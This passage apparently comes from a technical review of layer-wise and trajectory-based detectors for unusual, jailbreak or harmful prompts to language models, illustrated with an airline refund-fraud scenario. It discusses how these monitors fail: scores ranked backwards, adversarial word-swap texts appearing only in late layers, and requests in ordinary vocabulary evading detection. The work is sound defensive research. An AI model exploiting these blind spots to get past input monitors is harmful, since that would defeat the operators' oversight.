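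Wang and colleagues count a dataset as OOD if it exceeds the base model's abilities, so TV-Score may partly reflect how hard a problem is. The score still poorly predicted whether a particular answer was right, with rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$) of only 0.13 to 0.16, although the baselines did worse. Saghir notes that Wang and colleagues did not control for length, so length may also have affected the score.

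The score also misses answers whose distance is abnormally large but constant across layers. If normal answers never go beyond a distance of 5 and a new answer stays at 50 after every layer, its volatility is zero, so it ranks as perfectly normal.

The argument for TV-Score is strongest when answers are short and interchangeable. Wang and colleagues also found an advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model can answer only A, B, C or D. An airline's replies vary much more. Saghir's adaptation scores the input instead of the answer, so it does not benefit from the pattern collapse that motivated the method.

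### D²HScore: movement as a good sign

*D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, and makes the opposite assumption about movement. It assumes that token representations in a sound answer spread out within each layer and move a long way between layers, while those in a hallucinated answer bunch together and change little.

D²HScore measures these two properties separately. For an answer with $T$ tokens, let $c_l$ be the average of its hidden states at layer $l$. Dispersion is the average distance of the tokens from that centre, taken over all $L$ layers:

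$$\mathrm{Dispersion}=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_l^{(t)}-c_l\rVert_2.$$

For the second part, drift, the method finds the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token. It averages their hidden states into $g_l$ and measures how far this average moves:

$$\mathrm{Drift}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\lVert g_{l+1}-g_l\rVert_2.$$

The final score normalises drift and dispersion and weights them equally. Strictly speaking, only drift is processing-based, because dispersion compares tokens with one another within a layer.

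Even the drift can be a misleading measure of how meaning changes, because the method selects the high-attention tokens again at each layer. Suppose an answer has two tokens that don't move, at (0, 0) and (6, 0). If the first gets most of the attention at one layer and the second at the next, the drift is 6, even though only the attention has changed.

Ding and colleagues used five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and labelled an answer as hallucinated if it did not exactly match the correct one, so even arithmetic slips counted as hallucinations. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dispersion alone reached an AUROC of 0.74 and drift alone 0.76. The main results cover four benchmarks, two of which test mathematics, one general knowledge and one reading comprehension. D²HScore has the highest AUROC in 14 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, but often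 by a slight margin. On one pairing it scored 0.653, compared with 0.652 for the entropy of the model's predictions, a much simpler measure. Its AUROC on the mathematical benchmarks ranged from 0.62 to 0.76, which is useful for ranking answers but weak for an alarm.

Wang and colleagues treat large movement as a warning, while Ding and colleagues treat it as reassurance. Both findings can be true because one concerns unfamiliar problems and the other concerns wrong answers. They also measure movement differently, since a change in distance from a reference is not the same as the distance travelled. But a developer who wants to score customer messages still has no general rule for whether a lot of movement is suspicious.

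### Saghir's nine features

The trajectory radius uses the ID reference to estimate how much movement is normal, and counts both too much and too little as unusual. It therefore works without assuming whether OOD inputs show more or less movement than ID inputs.

Five of Saghir's nine features use the cosine similarity between a token's hidden states at adjacent layers. This is 1 if the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged and falls as the direction changes. Unlike the raw distances in D²HScore, it ignores the lengths of the vectors, which differ enormously. In Qwen3-0.6B, Saghir measured an average length of about 485 and a maximum of about 6,746, so a few huge vectors can dominate a raw distance. For an input of $T$ tokens, the average cosine for the step from layer $l$ to the next is

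$$c_l=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(h_l^{(t)},h_{l+1}^{(t)}\big).$$

The formula above leaves out the last token. The first version of the preprint described these features as measurements of the last token alone, but the revision gives this formula and uses it for every reported radius.

Churn is $1-c_l$, so it is high when a layer changes the vectors' directions a lot. Suppose a small model makes six steps, with average cosines of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Churn averages 0.25 over the first third and 0.15 over the last third, so the ratio of late to early churn is 0.6. Saghir reasoned that normal inputs should produce smooth transitions and that inputs that disrupt the model's usual processing should produce irregular ones.

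The next two features describe how far apart the tokens' hidden states are. The spread $q_l$ at layer $l$ is the standard deviation of each hidden-state coordinate across tokens, averaged over all $d$ coordinates. One feature is the slope of $q_l$ across the layers, and the other is how much $q_l$ varies across them.

Two more features compare the updates that attention and the MLP add at each layer. Let $A_l$ and $M_l$ be the average lengths of the attention and MLP outputs. Attention's share of the update is

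$$R_l=\frac{A_l}{A_l+M_l}.$$

If attention's outputs are three times as long as the MLP's in the early layers and equally long in the late ones, attention's share falls from 0.75 to 0.5, a shift of −0.25. The alignment $U_l$ is the average cosine between the two outputs. It is positive when they push a hidden state in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other.

| Group | Feature | Definition |
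|---|---|---|
| Cosine and churn | Mean cosine | Average of $c_l$ over all steps |
| | Minimum cosine | Smallest $c_l$ |
| | Late churn | Average of $1-c_l$ over the last third |
| | Churn ratio | Late churn divided by early churn |
| Token spread | Spread slope | Slope of the best-fitting line through $q_l$ |
| | Spread variation | Standard deviation of $q_l$ across layers |
| Attention and MLP | Alignment | Average of $U_l$ over all layers |
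| | Attention shift | Average $R_l$ in the last third minus the first third |
| Fixed early layer | Early cosine | $c_l$ at one-sixth of the depth |

(The full formulas add a tiny constant to the denominators of the two ratios to avoid division by zero.)

To turn the nine numbers into one score, Saghir subtracts each feature's mean in the ID reference and divides by its standard deviation there. If $z$ is the resulting vector and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the standardised reference features, the trajectory radius is

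$$r(x)=\sqrt{z^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z},$$

where $\lambda=0.001$ by default and keeps the matrix safely invertible.

The covariance matters because five of the features are calculated from the same list of cosines, so some will tend to rise and fall together in normal texts. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8 and we ignore $\lambda$, a text one standard deviation above the mean on both has a radius of about 1.05. A text one standard deviation above on the first and one below on the second has a radius of about 3.16, because normal texts rarely combine the values in that way. The radius can therefore flag a text whose individual features all look ordinary.

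Fitting the radius takes only normal texts, but choosing the features took labelled data. Saghir began with 21 candidates and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal gave the best average result on four labelled tasks (toxic chat, jailbreaks, hate speech and spam). The search also used the labels to decide, for each feature set and task, whether high or low scores counted as unusual. The average rose from 0.693 with all 21 features to a peak of 0.721 with nine, only slightly above the 0.719 with eight. Because the labels set the direction, the peak measures how well the scores separate the two classes, not how well they detect unusual texts without labels. When higher scores always count as more unusual, the same nine features average 0.628 on the same tasks.

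The nine features also contain almost no information about a text's content, so a sonnet and a refund request could have the same values. Because most of the features are averages over tokens, one strange token in a long message barely changes them, just as it barely changes an average embedding.

Keeping more of the trajectory does not clearly improve detection. The first version of the preprint also tested joining all the hidden states, compressing them with principal component analysis, and taking the Mahalanobis distance. This averaged only 0.547 to 0.610, but the comparison favored the nine features because they had been selected on the same tasks.

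### Learning the normal transitions

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, keep much more of the content. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately while leaving most features at zero. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "terms related to acquisitions and financial transactions".

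The detector runs an input through the 2-billion or 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, an open model. At each layer, a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features encodes every token, and the detector averages each feature's activation over the tokens. It then discards features that are common in all kinds of text and represents the input at that layer by the ten strongest that remain.

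The detector then learns which features normally follow which. Let $C_l(i,j)$ be the number of reference texts in which feature $i$ is active at layer $l-1$ and feature $j$ at layer $l$, and let $N_l(i)$ be the sum of these counts over all $j$. With $D$ features in the dictionary and a small constant $\alpha$, the estimated probability of the transition is

$$p_l(j\mid i)=\frac{C_l(i,j)+\alpha}{N_l(i)+\alpha D}.$$

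The anomaly score is the average of $-\log p_l(j\mid i)$ over all pairs of active features and all layers. Consider a small example with a dictionary of ten features, one feature kept per layer, and $\alpha=1$. If feature $i$ is active in ten reference texts and feature $j$ follows it in nine of them, the transition has probability $(9+1)/(10+10)=0.5$ and contributes about 0.69. A transition from $i$ that never occurs in the reference texts has probability $(0+1)/(10+10)=0.05$ and contributes about 3.0. Without $\alpha$, a single unseen transition would make the score infinite.

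Shaheen and Mendelson compare this with a likelihood ratio, which scores a text by how differently an ordinary model and a copy fine-tuned on the normal data rate its probability. In the harder tests, the normal and OOD texts come from the same dataset but belong to different topics or intents:

| Dataset | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
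| AGNews (range over four splits) | 0.88–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
| ROSTD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The transition detector is clearly better on news topics, about level on one set of assistant requests, and worse on the broadest one. Its AUROC is often lower with the larger model. In easier tests, with newsgroup posts as the reference and different datasets as OOD, it scored 0.917 to 0.988, while the likelihood ratio always scored above 0.99. If suitable SAEs already exist for the language model, the transition detector is more convenient in these tests because it doesn't require fine-tuning the model.

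CLINC150 is probably the closest of these datasets to a busy help desk, with 150 normal intents that range from banking queries to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result to intents that are finer-grained than the SAE's features, so that many intents share the same transitions. The breadth of the reference may also matter, because the more kinds of message count as normal, the fewer transitions would look new.

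One of their experiments compared single features with sequences of features across layers. They recorded which features appeared in normal texts at each layer, then scored new texts by how much they overlapped with that record. Single features gave a mean AUROC of 0.845 over 12 pairs of datasets, pairs of features from adjacent layers gave 0.916, and triples gave 0.913. This is decent evidence that transitions between layers carry information that a list of features misses. But the list records only whether a feature ever appeared, not how often, so a better single-feature score might close some of the gap. The experiment also has no k-NN baseline on ordinary embeddings.

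More elaborate models of the sequence didn't help. On the four AGNews splits, the simple table of transition probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent neural network and 0.912 for hierarchical temporal memory, another sequence model. The AUROC of hierarchical temporal memory fell to 0.753 when it used the strongest raw activations instead of SAE features. This comparison favours SAEs, but the raw-activation version kept only which 32 coordinates were strongest, which is a crude way to treat a dense hidden state.

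Readers can use the named features to inspect the detector's mistakes. With business news as the reference, the technology stories that looked most normal were largely about earnings and markets, such as one on Intel's profits. Calling these errors seems harsh, because the stories are about business. The explanations from individual transitions are less convincing. For each story, Shaheen and Mendelson list the active transitions with the highest $-\log p$. These are the least expected transitions, so they are an odd basis for explaining why the story looked normal. For a story about messaging software, one of the listed transitions leads to a feature for "electron interactions and superconductivity".

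This detector also doesn't cleanly separate the two signals, because a step from an acquisitions feature to a financial-reporting feature reflects both the subject of the text and how the model processes it. Its success on news topics therefore shows that a transition-based score can detect a change of subject, which the two-pathway hypothesis attributes to embeddings. It doesn't show that hidden intent can be detected from how the model processes a text.

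A simpler use of the same tool is to count the active features. *At the Edge of Understanding*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that unusual inputs, from subtle typos to jailbreak prompts, cause language models to use more spurious internal concepts. The paper uses this finding to measure how far a prompt has shifted from normal, and to fine-tune models so that their internal representations move back towards a normal baseline. For an airline, responding to such a wide range of inputs is both a strength and a drawback, because a score that rises for both typos and jailbreaks may not distinguish a hurried customer from an attacker.

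### An unusual path or an unusual reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, is more demanding. The goal is to determine whether a model produces an output for a different internal reason than the one that explains its outputs on normal inputs.

Suppose the airline's model approves a refund when its internal evidence for approval reaches 5 units. In normal cases, a component that matches the customer to the payment supplies all 5. In the thief's case, that component supplies none, but the model still approves the refund because a component that responds to sympathetic family stories supplies all 5.

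A detector could look for this in activations or attributions. Activations are the model's internal values, such as hidden states or SAE features. Attributions estimate how much each internal part contributed to a particular output. The sonnet request may produce very strange activations, but its attributions will look ordinary if the model declines it through the same mechanism it uses for every off-topic request. The thief's message could produce ordinary activations but strange attributions. In principle, this makes attributions better suited to detecting covert intent, though they require an output to explain and usually an extra backward pass through the network.

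The detectors described above do not measure how parts of the model affect its answer. BLOOD measures how one layer responds to the layer before it. Saghir's attention share comes closer because it separates two kinds of component, but it compares only the sizes of their updates, and a component can add a large vector to the hidden state without changing the answer.

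## At which layers do different kinds of unusual text show up?

The two-pathway hypothesis assumes that a text's topic is easy to read from its embedding, while its structure or intent emerges only as the model processes it. The endpoint embedding is poorly suited to testing this because it comes after every layer and so contains whatever the processing added. A fairer test is to compute the same kind of score at several depths and record where each kind of unusual text first stands out. If the assumption holds, the airline's sonnet request should look odd at the first layer or soon after, while the thief's refund request should look odd only deeper in the network, if at all.

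### Rare words, bad grammar and implausible events

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, ran this kind of test on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three early language models with twelve layers each. At every layer they fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences. A new token's surprisal at that layer is the negative logarithm of its probability density under the curve,

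$$G=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_M^2+D\log 2\pi+\log|\Sigma|\big),$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Within a layer only the Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ differs from token to token, so this is the familiar distance score in another form. A sentence's surprisal is the sum over its tokens.

They then compared pairs of sentences, one normal and one odd, that usually differed in a single word. The odd sentence could break a grammatical rule ("The cats won't eating the food"), pair a verb with an unsuitable noun ("The cats won't bake the food"), or describe an unlikely event ("The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served"). For each layer, they calculated the gap as the average difference in surprisal divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For example, if the odd sentences in two pairs have surprisals 1 and 3 units higher than the normal ones, the average is 2,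 the standard deviation is 1 and the gap is 2.

In the lowest layers, surprisal mostly followed word frequency, with rare words far from the centre of the curve. This effect weakened in higher layers. RoBERTa's gap for grammatical errors first appeared at layers 3 to 4, and its gap for unsuitable verbs generally appeared at layer 9 or later. Unlikely events produced almost no gap at any layer.

The progression from words to grammar to meaning holds only for RoBERTa. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors produced a gap. Even in RoBERTa, one set of unsuitable verbs (a pilot "amazed the airplane") stood out as early as the grammatical errors did, and Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the real dividing line may be something other than grammar versus meaning.

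The waitress sentence is the closest of these to the refund message. It is grammatical, all its words belong in a restaurant, and the only odd thing is who served whom. At RoBERTa's best layer, the implausible sentence had the higher surprisal in just 43% of such pairs, which is no better than guessing. (One of the four sets of unlikely events did reach 75%, above chance, but it came from only 30 groups of sentences.)

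RoBERTa had some of the information that the Gaussian score missed. With the key word blanked out, it favored the likelier word in 94% of sentence pairs like one in which prosecutors accuse either "defendants" or "sheriffs". The Gaussian score picked out the odd sentence in 49% of the same kind of pair. A distance score may therefore find nothing at any layer even when the model has information about the anomaly, because that information may not push token vectors away from the normal region.

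The paired design also makes the score look better than it would in deployment, even for the anomalies it detects well. A deployed detector never receives a matching normal version of a suspicious message, so it has to compare that message with others that differ in length, subject and style. RoBERTa's 97% accuracy on subject-verb errors therefore doesn't estimate how well the same score would pick ungrammatical messages out of the airline's traffic.

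The score worked best at layer 9 in BERT, layer 11 in RoBERTa and layer 6 in XLNet. It dropped sharply at the last layer in all three, which is also relevant to the endpoint embedding. Li, Zhu and colleagues think the last layer is probably specialised for the prediction task the models were trained on.

### Why adversarial text appears late

Chiang and Lee (2022) study adversarial texts as well as OOD texts in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*. They used BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to classify film reviews or news stories. Their OOD texts came from other datasets, including restaurant reviews. To make adversarial texts, they used four programs that swap words for synonyms until the classifier gives the wrong answer, changing fewer than a quarter of the words. At each layer, they fitted one Gaussian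 per class to normal training texts and scored each new text by how well it fit the best-matching class.

The OOD texts stood out starting at the first layer. The adversarial texts looked normal there and stayed hard to detect until about layer 10 of 12, where detection improved abruptly. Chiang and Lee found this pattern in every combination of datasets and attacks they tried. The pattern is the best older evidence for the two-pathway hypothesis, because the OOD texts have unfamiliar content, while the adversarial texts have familiar content with a hidden problem.

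However, part of the late signal comes from how the attack selects texts. The programs keep a rewritten text only if it changes the classifier's answer, so a small change in the input must grow into a large change by the output, and it must appear in some late layer. The airline's thief wrote and sent one message, without choosing it for its effect on the model. A closer match to the attack would be a fraudster who tries fifty wordings and keeps the one that gets the refund approved.

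The early signal also reflects more than unusual words. Chiang and Lee compared the texts by weighted word counts before looking inside the models. OOD texts usually had a different vocabulary from the reference, but when the reference was news, the film reviews were closer to the average news story than other news stories were. The first layer still separated the reviews from the news. Length is one possible reason for the similar word counts, because the reviews are much longer than the news items and a long text contains enough common words to resemble an average.

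Unusual content can also become harder to detect in deeper layers. With long film reviews as the reference, short film reviews and restaurant reviews looked more normal in the deeper layers, while news stories could stay clearly different. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning for sentiment can blur differences in subject. A detector that uses only the last layers of a model fine-tuned this way could miss texts that a first-layer detector would catch.

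### Do deep layers leave the words behind?

The hypothesis is easier to believe if a model gradually replaces wording with meaning, so that its deeper layers represent what a customer wants and no longer the words the customer used. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two much newer models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on two large models trained to produce embeddings.

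Their test uses three texts at a time. An airline version might start with "Refund my ticket to my mother's card." The second text is a paraphrase in other words, such as "Please return what I paid for the flight to my mum's card." The third is a distractor with the same words and a different meaning, such as "Refund my mother's ticket to my card." If $a$, $p$ and $d$ are the original, paraphrase and distractor, a layer passes when

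$$\mathrm{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\mathrm{dist}(a,d),\,\mathrm{dist}(p,d)\}.$$

If the original is at a distance of 0.5 from the paraphrase and 0.3 from the distractor, the layer fails, because the text that shares the original's words is closer to it than the text that shares its meaning. A layer that arranged the three texts at random would pass a third of the time.

Failures became less common in the later layers but never disappeared. The specialised embedding models were nearly perfect on texts that differed only in the name of a person or place, but they struggled on a harder benchmark when the edit changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. The refund example changes a relation.

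Rizwan and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover each token's identity from its hidden state. Recovery was easy in the first layers, hardest around the middle of the network, and somewhat easier again later on. Scores on several standard tests of meaning also stalled or fell around 40% to 60% of the way through. The best scores on these tests generally came in the last few layers, though not always the final one, which is similar to the older result for BERT and related models.

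*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with single words. Across nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, representations of the same word used in different senses were more alike than representations of synonyms. The paper's measure of this word-form effect fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers of GPT-2, but it stayed above zero at every layer of every model.

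For the airline, these findings support half of the hypothesis and weaken the other half. If texts with the same words stay close together even in deep layers, a fraudulent request in everyday refund vocabulary will tend to be close to honest ones, and embedding distance will tend to miss it. But a trajectory consists of the same hidden states that Rizwan and colleagues measured, so using more layers does not by itself remove the influence of wording on a trajectory score.

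Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, try to escape it by discarding the hidden states and keeping only the changes between them. Their abstract claims that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of one layer) learn surface word patterns instead of the underlying reasoning. The introduction is more careful, and says only that probes "may" do so. Their alternative calculates the displacement

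$$\Delta h_l^{(t)}=h_{l+1}^{(t)}-h_l^{(t)}$$

for every token and layer, then trains a small recurrent network on the whole sequence. They report that it beats linear probes at telling toxic intent from toxic words that someone merely quotes or discusses.

Subtracting a token's hidden state before a layer from its hidden state after that layer removes whatever the layer left unchanged. If the state moves from (10, 1) to (10, 3), the displacement is (0, 2), which no longer contains the large first number that might encode the word itself. The word can still affect the displacement because each layer computes its update from the current hidden state. A token's displacements also add up to its final hidden state minus its starting vector. A network that reads the full sequence could learn word patterns from the individual displacements or from their sum, so better results with displacements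 don't prove that it has stopped using those patterns.

Like the oracle classifier, the recurrent network needs labelled examples, so the airline can't build it. Damirchi and colleagues also tested measures that don't need a trained network, including the length of each displacement and how sharply the path turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, length was the best of these at picking out correct answers, but its advantage wasn't consistent across benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-14B, none came near the accuracy of choosing the answer the model rated most probable. This is discouraging for hand-made trajectory features in general, although picking correct answers is a different task from spotting unusual inputs.

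### Layer 0 against the final layer

The first version of Saghir's preprint applied k-NN distance to the average hidden state at layer 0, before any attention or MLP, and at the final layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, the layer-0 average ignores word order because the model uses position only in attention. "Refund my ticket to my mother's card" and "Refund my mother's ticket to my card" therefore have the same layer-0 average, and any difference between them at the final layer must come from processing.

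The first two columns of numbers give the AUROC after length matching. The last column gives the change in separability, which does not depend on the direction of the score.

| Task | Layer 0 | Final layer | Change in AUROC | Change in separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.389 | 0.684 | +0.295 | +0.073 |
| Spam | 0.442 | 0.939 | +0.497 | +0.381 |
| HateSpeech | 0.585 | 0.530 | −0.055 | −0.055 |

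The layer-0 result for jailbreaks, 0.389, is well below 0.5, which suggests that the score already separated jailbreaks from normal prompts but ranked them backwards, with jailbreaks closer to the reference. If so, flipping the score would give 0.611, and only 0.073 of the improvement from the layers comes from separating the groups better. The rest comes from reversing the ranking, which is still useful in practice because an operator with no labelled jailbreaks wouldn't know to flip the score.

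A score below 0.5 can mean a reversed signal or no signal, and telling them apart depends on the number of texts used. Saghir's revision has 86 jailbreaks and 86 normal prompts in its development data after length matching. If the first version used about as many, an uninformative score would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.044, so 0.389 is two and a half typical errors below 0.5 and probably reflects a real reversal. Spam has only 59 texts in each group, which gives a typical error of about 0.053. Its layer-0 score of 0.442 is about one such error below 0.5, so it is consistent with no signal.

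Spam is therefore the clearest case of processing improving detection. This fits poorly with the two-pathway hypothesis, because spam texts tend to contain telltale words, such as "free" and "prize", and so should be detectable before any processing. The final-layer k-NN distance is also an embedding-based signal. Its score of 0.939 shows that a good embedding can depend heavily on processing, but it doesn't show that a trajectory score would work better.

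Hate speech shows the opposite pattern. The layer-0 score of 0.585 for hateful tweets is probably a real but weak signal, while the final-layer score of 0.530, after 28 layers of processing, is within the range of chance. Slurs and other distinctive words may stand out in a plain average of word vectors, and later layers may blur the difference.

The first version's figure of 0.659 for ToxicChat, a set of toxic and non-toxic messages to a chatbot, needs more caution. The revision fixes the direction of every score in advance, and its final-layer k-NN distance gets 0.336 on the development data. Reversing the direction gives 0.664, close to the earlier figure. The 0.659 is most likely a final-layer score whose direction had been flipped, so it would measure separability rather than detection.

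The revision drops the layer-0 comparison but tests the final-layer distance on held-out texts. Spam remains easy to detect, at 0.891, while the score for jailbreaks falls to 0.584, although only 18 jailbreaks were left after length matching. Comparing only layer 0 and the final layer also doesn't show where in the network the spam signal appears. Several of the other studies found the strongest signal before the last layer, so a well-chosen single layer might score higher than the final one.

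### Attention or MLPs?

Saghir also hypothesizes that odd structure shows up mainly in attention and odd content mainly in the MLPs. To test this, the first version used circuit attribution to compare the contributions of attention and the MLPs. The balance between them differed across types of task (p = 0.022). This result is suggestive, but the p-value doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to be useful to an operator.

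Attribution scores are estimates, and researchers often check them by patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and measure what changes. In the airline example, they could take an attention output from an honest refund request and insert it while the model processes the thief's request. If the internal signal that made the thief's message look odd then disappears, the attention output that was replaced helped produce that signal.

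Saghir also ran patching tests, but the results as a whole did not carry over well to a second model, a Llama model that agreed with the original on two of four tasks. If agreement means that the same type of component ranks higher in both models, chance alone would produce two matches on average.

The revision omits the attribution analysis, the patching tests and the p-value. Its remaining finding is narrower and concerns two of the nine trajectory features, the alignment between attention and MLP outputs and the shift in attention's share of the update. Removing both lowers the trajectory radius's AUROC on jailbreaks from 0.850 to 0.627 and changes it by less than 0.02 on the other three tasks. The two features improve jailbreak AUROC in all five models Saghir tried, by 0.069 to 0.242, and the gain in Qwen3-0.6B persists under stricter length matching.

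This fits the idea that jailbreaks disturb the balance between attention and MLPs, but the comparison overstates how much detection depends on that balance. A smaller set of five features, which doesn't measure attention or MLPs separately, reaches 0.774 on the same jailbreak data, so most of the signal is available from the hidden states alone. The normal prompts and the jailbreaks also came from different collections, so the two component features may partly reflect how each collection was written and formatted.

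## Which signal catches harmful requests written in ordinary words?

The thief's refund request is hard to detect because all its words are normal for an airline. A harmless request can be just as hard to classify if it contains an alarming word that few airline customers use, as in "I missed my flight because of a bomb scare. Can I have my money back?" A detector that responds mostly to vocabulary will miss the thief's request and flag this one, so a fair test needs both kinds of message.

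XSTest, one of the benchmarks on which T3 performed poorly, covers the second kind. Its safe prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Most of the evidence for the first kind comes from jailbreaks, which are an imperfect substitute. In Saghir's data, the average jailbreak has 331 tokens, compared with 103 for a normal prompt. It uses "you" about 13 times and contains about eight words such as "prompt" or "instruction". The thief's message is short and has none of these features.

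Saghir also measured how much vocabulary the normal and OOD texts share, dividing the number of words found in both groups by the number found in either. The overlap is 0.26 for jailbreaks, which the two-pathway hypothesis treats as opaque, and 0.25 for newsgroup posts on different topics, where words such as "Jesus" and "god" identify the OOD texts. This measure therefore doesn't put jailbreaks and changes of topic at opposite ends of the spectrum.

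### Why an AUROC of 0.10 is a strong signal

If embeddings carry no information about jailbreaks, a score based on them should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The first version of Saghir's preprint tested seven separate sentence encoders, with 22 million to 4 billion parameters:

| Encoder | Jailbreak | ToxicChat | Newsgroup topics | Spam | HateSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (22M) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
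| BGE-small (33M) | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| BGE-base (109M) | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| BGE-large (335M) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| E5-large (335M) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Qwen (0.6B) | 0.11 | 0.52 | – | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen (4B) | 0.14 | 0.45 | – | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Saghir concluded that larger encoders don't separate the two groups when they share vocabulary. This is roughly right on ToxicChat, where the scores are never far from chance, but wrong on jailbreaks for six of the seven encoders. With BGE-large, a random jailbreak looks less normal than a random normal prompt only about one time in ten (uncertainty interval 0.08 to 0.13). The embeddings separate the groups well, but the score ranks them in the wrong order. Only MiniLM, at 0.48, looks uninformative.

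Reversing the BGE-large score would give 0.90 on jailbreaks but lower the result on newsgroup topics from 0.67 to 0.33. Text length may partly explain why the scores are reversed on jailbreaks, since the MiniLM figures also appear in a table of results without length matching.

T3 doesn't show this reversal on JailbreakBench, even though its encoders come from the same three families (Qwen, BGE and E5). Its density model may be the reason, but the tests used different normal data, so comparing them can't confirm this. In the T3 paper, plain k-NN distance also ranked some adversarial prompts backwards, so the reversal isn't unique to Saghir's experiment.

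### HERALD: following a harm direction through the layers

A developer who has labeled examples of harm can use them to determine which way the score should point. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses labels this way and tracks the result across layers. Its detector, HERALD, relies on the observation that a harmful prompt's hidden states increasingly align with a "harm direction" as they pass through the model, while those of a benign prompt show no steady trend.

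HERALD starts by learning one harm direction for each layer. It takes the last token's hidden state for many prompts labelled harmful or safe, then applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the variation within each class. If $\mu_l^{\text{harm}}$ and $\mu_l^{\text{safe}}$ are the class averages at layer $l$, and $S_l$ describes the variation within the classes, the direction is

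$$v_l \propto S_l^{-1}\big(\mu_l^{\text{harm}}-\mu_l^{\text{safe}}\big).$$

Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2), and the within-class variances are 4 and 1 with no correlation. The direction is then proportional to (0.5, 2), so the second coordinate counts for more because prompts of the same class vary less in it. Mahalanobis distance uses the same kind of scaling.

For a new prompt, HERALD computes the cosine between its last-token hidden state and the harm direction at each layer:

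$$p_l=\cos(h_l,v_l).$$

HERALD then summarises the sequence of projections in seven numbers. The table below shows them for two invented prompts in a four-layer model, with projections of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for prompt A and 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.4 for prompt B. The example uses an onset threshold of 0.2, whereas HERALD sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training projections.

| Feature | Definition | Prompt A | Prompt B |
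|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | Projection at the last layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | Average projection | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total rise | Last projection minus first | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Curvature | Average size of the change in slope between steps | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | Share of steps that go up | 1 | 0.67 |
| Onset layer | First layer above the threshold | 3 | 4 |
| Onset value | Projection at that layer | 0.3 | 0.4 |

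A score based only on the last layer would not distinguish between the two prompts. HERALD passes all seven features to a neural network with fewer than 300 parameters, which learns from the labels how to combine them.

### How much does the path add?

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix, a labelled set of harmful and safe prompts, and tested it on eight benchmarks with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 for harmful prompts combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, and macro-F1 averages it with the F1 for safe prompts. Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the threshold chosen for flagging prompts.

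The table compares HERALD with an embedding classifier and with a version of HERALD that uses only the final projection. The last two columns give results on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts.

| Model | Embedding classifier, average | Final projection only, average | HERALD, average | Embedding classifier, WildJailbreak | HERALD, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.0 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 95.8 |
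| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 94.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 84.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 94.2 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 79.6 | 92.1 |

HERALD beats the embedding classifier with every model, by as much as 16 points on WildJailbreak, but the final projection alone, which is an embedding-based signal, provides most of the average gain. The other six features add 1.3 to 1.9 points on average. On WildJailbreak with OLMo2-7B, they raise the score from 96.3 to 98.4. The whole path scores only 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than the best single layer, chosen with validation data, in the three models for which the paper reports figures.

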